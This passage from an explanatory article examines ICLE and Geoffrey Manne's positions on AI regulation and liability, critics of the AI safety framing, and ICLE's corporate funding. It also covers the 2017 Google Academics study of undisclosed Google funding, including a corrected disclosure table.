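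Weil's proposal probably comes closest to common ground. He relies on courts, as Manne does, and Stout and colleagues had themselves suggested examining strict liability. But in its 2024 comments on dual-use models, ICLE warned that strict liability was "particularly ill-suited" to much of AI and wanted responsibility to fall on whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply. When the fault lies in a model that millions of people use, that will often be the developer. Weil would also make companies pay for disasters that did not happen, which is hard to reconcile with a demand for tangible harm.

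### The case for caution about caution

Nobody knows p. If multiplying a guess by an enormous N were enough to justify a restriction, almost any restriction would be justified, including ones that contradict each other. Rules could even make a catastrophe more likely. Hammond feared that regulating existing products would push investment towards more powerful and more dangerous models. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, argues that people will need AI to defend themselves against AI, and that centralised oversight could slow the spread of those defences. These are good replies to anyone who wants to license everything based on an invented number, but they don't show that p is below one in a thousand.

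Rules can also protect incumbents, which matters if there are already few AI developers. Stout and colleagues noted that a large company can absorb $1 million a year in compliance costs more easily than a new one can, and that if a regulation raises smaller competitors' costs by $2 a unit, the dominant firm may be able to raise its own price by as much as $2. They had in mind OpenAI, whose chief executive had just asked the Senate for a regulator. Lawmakers can exempt small firms, and some proposals apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. But Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that start-ups reject the claim that such exemptions spare them.

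Delay can also do harm. Stout and colleagues cited a study that found Japan's retreat from nuclear power after the Fukushima accident reduced energy use and so increased deaths. If a licensing scheme held up useful medicines, F might be 1,000 instead of 10. The expected loss would then be 990 from intervening and 100 from waiting, so the rule would favour waiting. Safety advocates who are generous in estimating N ought to be equally careful about F.

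By May 2026 Stout no longer seemed to treat the risks as hypothetical. Asking whether AI is risky, he wrote, "Of course it is." He objected to a plan for licensed private verifiers because the companies they assess would pay them, as bond issuers pay credit-rating agencies. He preferred controls on particular dangerous capabilities, and thought identity checks were worth considering for customers who want access to the most sensitive ones. Identity checks are an ex ante rule, so his disagreement with the safety advocates is now partly about which ex ante rules to have. He was writing for himself, however, and Manne did not sign the post.

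The filing that Manne did sign, in 2023, left open a change of position if the technology progressed, and the technology has progressed. AI systems now carry out long software tasks with little supervision, which is more than the phrase "prediction engines" suggests. This progress doesn't establish the probability of a catastrophe, but it weakens the filing's reason for setting the question aside.

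### Critics who distrust talk of rogue AI

Many of Manne's other opponents would not use the safety argument. The neo-Brandeisian Tim Wu said in 2023 that he did not favour heavy compliance costs for new companies or rules against "more abstract harms", and Stout quoted him with approval. The same year, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers criticised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They thought its talk of powerful future minds distracted from harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power.

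Their complaint about hypothetical risks resembles ICLE's, but unlike ICLE they wanted immediate regulation. Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, also argued that companies "should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful", in a passage Goodman quoted. This would put the burden of proof on developers even for ordinary products, which goes well beyond Hammond's plan for the most powerful models. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group asked the government to give urgent attention to both present harms and uncertain future ones.

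## ICLE's funding and the question of independence

ICLE admits that it takes money from some of the companies it writes about, but its critics argue that readers have not always been told about this funding.

### Who pays for ICLE

In September 2025 the disclosure page on Truth on the Market listed fifteen past or present donors to ICLE, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, AT&T, Comcast, Verizon, Intel, SpaceX and Monsanto, along with trade groups for film studios, broadcasters and cable companies. The list is explicitly incomplete ("including (but not limited to)") and has no amounts or dates, so a reader can't tell which companies still give.

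Amazon, Google and Facebook's parent company, Meta, all build AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are not on the list, although Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Readers of the 2024 filing on AI competition would want to know this because the filing defended such investments.

ICLE files its tax returns under its legal name, International Policy Network. Its revenue rose from $2.25 million in 2019 to $7.37 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *International Policy Network*. Contributions made up 96 per cent of the 2024 total, and Manne's salary that year was $505,000. He became president of that entity only in December 2018, so its older returns probably contain nothing about who paid for ICLE's early work on Google.

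American charities report their largest donors to the tax authorities, but most can keep the names from the public. ICLE's 2024 return, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *International Policy Network Us Inc*, withholds them. It does show how much ICLE depends on large gifts, because of a test that ICLE uses to qualify as a public charity. At least a third of its support over five years has to come from the general public, and a private donor's gifts count towards that third only up to 2 per cent of total support. ICLE's total for 2020 to 2024 was $26.2 million, which put the limit at about $524,000 per donor. Gifts above the limit came to $14.4 million, out of $25.6 million in contributions. (The $25.6 million leaves out $3 million that ICLE received in 2020, perhaps because the test excludes unusual gifts.)

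Each donor who went over the limit gave $524,000 plus a share of the $14.4 million. There were at most 21 such donors, since 22 would have given more than ICLE received. Together, these donors provided at least 58 per cent of the contributions. They could be technology companies, foundations or rich individuals.

Nonprofit donors have to publish their grants, so some of ICLE's funding is traceable. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, reports a $592,000 gift from the Charles Koch Institute in 2021. For 2022, Cause IQ lists $125,000 from the Sarah Scaife Foundation, $75,000 from the cable industry's trade group, and $100,000 from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members have included Google. Those three grants were about 6 per cent of ICLE's contributions that year. Companies don't have to publish their gifts in the same way, so the traceable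 grants may understate how much comes from business.

InfluenceWatch also claims that ICLE does not disclose its donors, which is too strong given the list on the blog. But other think tanks disclose more. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation names the supporters who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, and ITIF's *Our Supporters* includes Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. (One of the others is "Anonymous".)

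### The 2017 study

In July 2017 the Google Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc* identified 329 papers from 2005 to 2017 that Google had "in some way funded". All dealt with policy questions that mattered to the company, such as antitrust, privacy and copyright. The project, now the Tech Transparency Project, is part of the Campaign for Accountability, a Washington nonprofit.

Its researchers started with conference programmes and academics' CVs, then searched Google Scholar for policy papers by people who had received Google research awards, papers that acknowledged Google funding, and other papers by authors who had acknowledged such funding or whose ties to Google the researchers already knew about. An analyst checked the results by hand.

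The papers were not a random sample. The second search could find only papers that disclosed the funding, while the third was designed to find papers that did not. The proportion of papers that did not disclose their funding therefore depends partly on how many papers each search found, and it may not hold for Google-funded research in general.

The project counted funding as direct if Google had paid the author and as indirect if it had paid an institution where the author worked or had an affiliation.

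| | Direct funding | Indirect funding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 94 | 19 | 113 |
| Not disclosed | 85 | 131 | 216 |
| Total | 179 | 150 | 329 |
| Share not disclosed | 47% | 87% | 66% |

The study prints 29 where this table has 19, but only 19 fits its totals. A more important mistake is its finding that authors failed to disclose direct funding in 26 per cent of cases, which divides 85 by all 329 papers. Dividing by the 179 directly funded papers, as it should have, gives 47 per cent, so the project understated its best evidence. The indirect cases, where the obligation to disclose is less clear, raise its headline figure to 66 per cent.

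### The charge against Manne

The study criticises Manne by name. It lists ten papers from 2010 to 2016 in which it says he supported Google's positions, and finds that he disclosed Google's support in four. It acknowledges that he also disclosed it in testimony to Congress and in some op-eds, and that Google named ICLE on its website as a group it funded.

Five of the ten papers have Google or search in their titles, and three of those five had disclosures. The two without disclosures were a January 2011 paper on whether search engines are "essential facilities", which their owners might have to share with competitors, and a July 2013 paper on the FTC's case against Google. These two omissions are the hardest to excuse, because Google's interest in the papers was obvious. The other five papers covered broader subjects, such as how antitrust should treat data and privacy, and only one had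 a disclosure. Google cared about those subjects, as did many other companies.

Manne may have disclosed funding more often than the study found. Three days after publishing it, the Tech Transparency Project conceded in its *Google Academics Inc. Update* that some authors had disclosed funding in the final versions of their papers but not in drafts posted online. The update does not mention Manne's papers, so it neither corrects nor confirms the study's count of four.

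The study's other material on Manne is weaker. It reports that his father, the legal scholar Henry Manne, held seminars for judges with tobacco money, which has no bearing on whether the son was right about Google. It also quotes Manne telling the *New York Times* in 2015 that the problems in the Microsoft antitrust case would have disappeared if enforcers had waited. That was a defence of Google, but it was also Easterbrook's theory, and Manne was applying it to one of Google's competitors. (He had worked for that competitor too.)

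### Objections to the study

The project criticised academics for hiding their funders while hiding most of its own. Roberts (2016), in *Oracle Is Funding a New Anti-Google Group*, reported that Oracle, a software company then fighting Google in court over the Java programming language, had confirmed it was "one of many" contributors. The Campaign for Accountability refused to name the others.

This is hypocritical, but it doesn't make the count wrong. Anyone who dismisses the study only because of Oracle's money would also have to dismiss Manne's papers because of Google's.

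The objection to the indirect category is more serious. Google's *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research* called the study "highly misleading" because it counted work supported by any organisation that Google had joined or given money to. Google added that many of the listed academics had heavily criticised the company.

Annemarie Bridy and Aaron Perzanowski, two law professors named in the database, made a similar complaint in *Academics on Google's payroll?* (2017), calling the method "sloppy". Bridy had an unpaid affiliation with a Stanford centre that took Google's money, and Perzanowski had written papers with someone whose employers had taken it. They still thought the project had found "some troubling examples" of undisclosed funding.

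The project removed Bridy's two papers within days. It kept Perzanowski's, replying that the database had listed his co-author as the funded author. It also admitted that two other authors had disclosed the funding it had accused them of omitting, and it dropped a paper written before its author's Google fellowship began. These corrections made little difference to the totals. The web version, Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc*, has 330 papers, 65 per cent of which did not disclose funding.

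The project argued that it should count indirect funding because companies could otherwise avoid disclosure by paying an academic's employer. That seems right for Manne, who founded ICLE, runs it and draws his salary from it, even if one objects to listing unpaid affiliates. Google also said it required the people and institutions it funded to disclose its support properly. If that requirement applied to general gifts to ICLE, any paper on Google without a disclosure failed to meet it.

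A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group. It found that the "overwhelming majority" of the papers tended to support Google's positions, but it didn't measure how often unfunded scholars reached the same conclusions on the same questions. Without that comparison, it's impossible to tell how much of the agreement was due to the funding.

### The Antitrust Education Project

In August 2023 the Tech Transparency Project's *Under Antitrust Pressure, Amazon Taps Bork Legacy* described another of Manne's ties to a technology company: he had joined the advisory board of the Antitrust Education Project, which Amazon funded. Robert Bork Jr., whose public relations firm has had Google as a client, helped found the group in January 2021. Its purpose was to defend the consumer welfare standard, which his father, a judge and legal scholar, had argued for. Manne's co-author Joshua Wright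 also joined the advisory board. Amazon reported giving the group "$10,000 or more" in 2021 and 2022.

The group campaigned against Lina Khan, whose best-known article proposed a new approach to antitrust and used Amazon as the test case. It tweeted about her more than 300 times. Bork also attacked her in op-eds and blog posts without mentioning Amazon's money. Manne had separately accused her of a "vendetta against tech".

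The article doesn't show that anyone paid Manne for this role, or that he had any part in what the group published. Amazon's gifts may have been small. But Amazon had given money to both ICLE and Bork's group, and a senator who heard the same criticism of Khan from each might have taken them for independent sources.

The 2017 study had made a similar point, calling the papers an "echo chamber" because 119 of the 329 cited at least one other paper on the list. That evidence is weaker, since scholars who write about the same narrow subject cite one another anyway.

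### Whether a tie is a conflict

Manne's general answer to such criticism is on the Truth on the Market disclosure page, an unsigned collective statement that does not discuss the 2017 study. The blog's authors write that they developed their views over long periods and have never changed them for money, though they joke that this may only mean that "no one has yet offered us enough to do so". They therefore do not regard their financial ties as "conflicts", and let each author decide which ones to disclose and how.

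Manne's views plausibly came before the funding, since his argument is largely the one Easterbrook made in 1984, long before Google existed. But a conflict of interest usually means a situation that could bias someone's judgement, whether or not it does. A judge who owned shares in Google could not hear its case, even if she sincerely believed she would rule the same way without them. Manne is an advocate, so nobody expects him to step aside, but his readers still have a reason to want to know about the funding.

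ICLE's donors also disagree with one another. In its reply to the 2017 study, Google named AT&T and the film studios' trade group among the organisations that fund attacks on it, and both are on ICLE's donor list. ICLE can't please all its donors when they disagree, which gives it some protection against control by any one of them. A critic could check whether ICLE's positions on the questions that divide them, such as copyright, track its funding. This test would be less useful for antitrust, because nearly every large company on the list benefits from a rule that makes it harder to condemn a large company's conduct.

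### How money can matter without changing minds

Giorgio Monti and Magali Eben helped write the disclosure policy of the Academic Society for Competition Law. In a 2025 interview with ProMarket, Monti argued that readers should judge a paper's merits separately from its funding and treat a conflict of interest as a sign of risk. He was more worried about which research gets funded. His impression was that companies like to pay for work showing that enforcement goes wrong or that agencies need more evidence before they act, and seldom pay for work on how to regulate better. He called the demand for more evidence "raising agencies' costs".

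Monti did not name Manne or ICLE, and he stressed that he had no systematic data. Still, the demand for more evidence is close to what Manne asks of enforcers. Eben suspected a further effect, that public funders spend money answering industry's arguments and neglect questions that matter more to the public.

Funding can shift the balance of papers that agencies receive even if every scholar is sincere. Suppose 100 scholars write about antitrust, 50 favouring restraint and 50 favouring more enforcement, and each sends the agencies one paper a year. Companies then pay 20 of the scholars who favour restraint to write full time, and those 20 send five papers each. The agencies now get 130 papers for restraint and 50 for enforcement, although nobody has changed their mind.

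According to its accounts, ICLE spent $3.3 million on salaries and benefits and $1.1 million on outside research services in 2024. It also gave research grants to six people in the United States and honoraria to 38. It reported no lobbying, but for tax purposes lobbying means trying to influence legislation, so comments to agencies don't count. With 16 employees, ICLE can answer more government consultations than an antitrust academic who also teaches.

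Donors can also choose the questions ICLE studies. CCIA gave its $100,000 partly for an analysis of "whether adtech markets should be regulated like financial markets". That wording leaves the answer open, but Google is one of the biggest companies in online advertising, and CCIA knew ICLE's views when it funded the work.

Disclosure only partly solves this. A reader who knows that Google funded a paper can discount it, but can't read the papers that were never written because nobody funded them. The discount also varies by reader. ProMarket's editor described research by Barrios and colleagues in which experts in a paper's own field marked it down least for conflicts of interest, experts from other fields marked it down more, and the general public marked it down most. ICLE writes largely for antitrust specialists, who on that evidence would be the least suspicious.

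Corporate funding doesn't always bring agreement. The Tech Transparency Project's *Find Out Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding* (2021) lists the American Antitrust Institute, which generally favours stronger enforcement, among the 58 organisations that had received money from all three of Google, Facebook and Amazon. But a donor seems to have had more direct influence at the New America Foundation, a left-leaning think tank. The same article says the foundation forced out a prominent critic of Google, reportedly after a complaint from Eric Schmidt, who chaired Google's parent company and was a major donor. The project's accounts of Manne describe nothing like this at ICLE, though a donor would have less reason to complain about a centre whose founder already favoured restraint.
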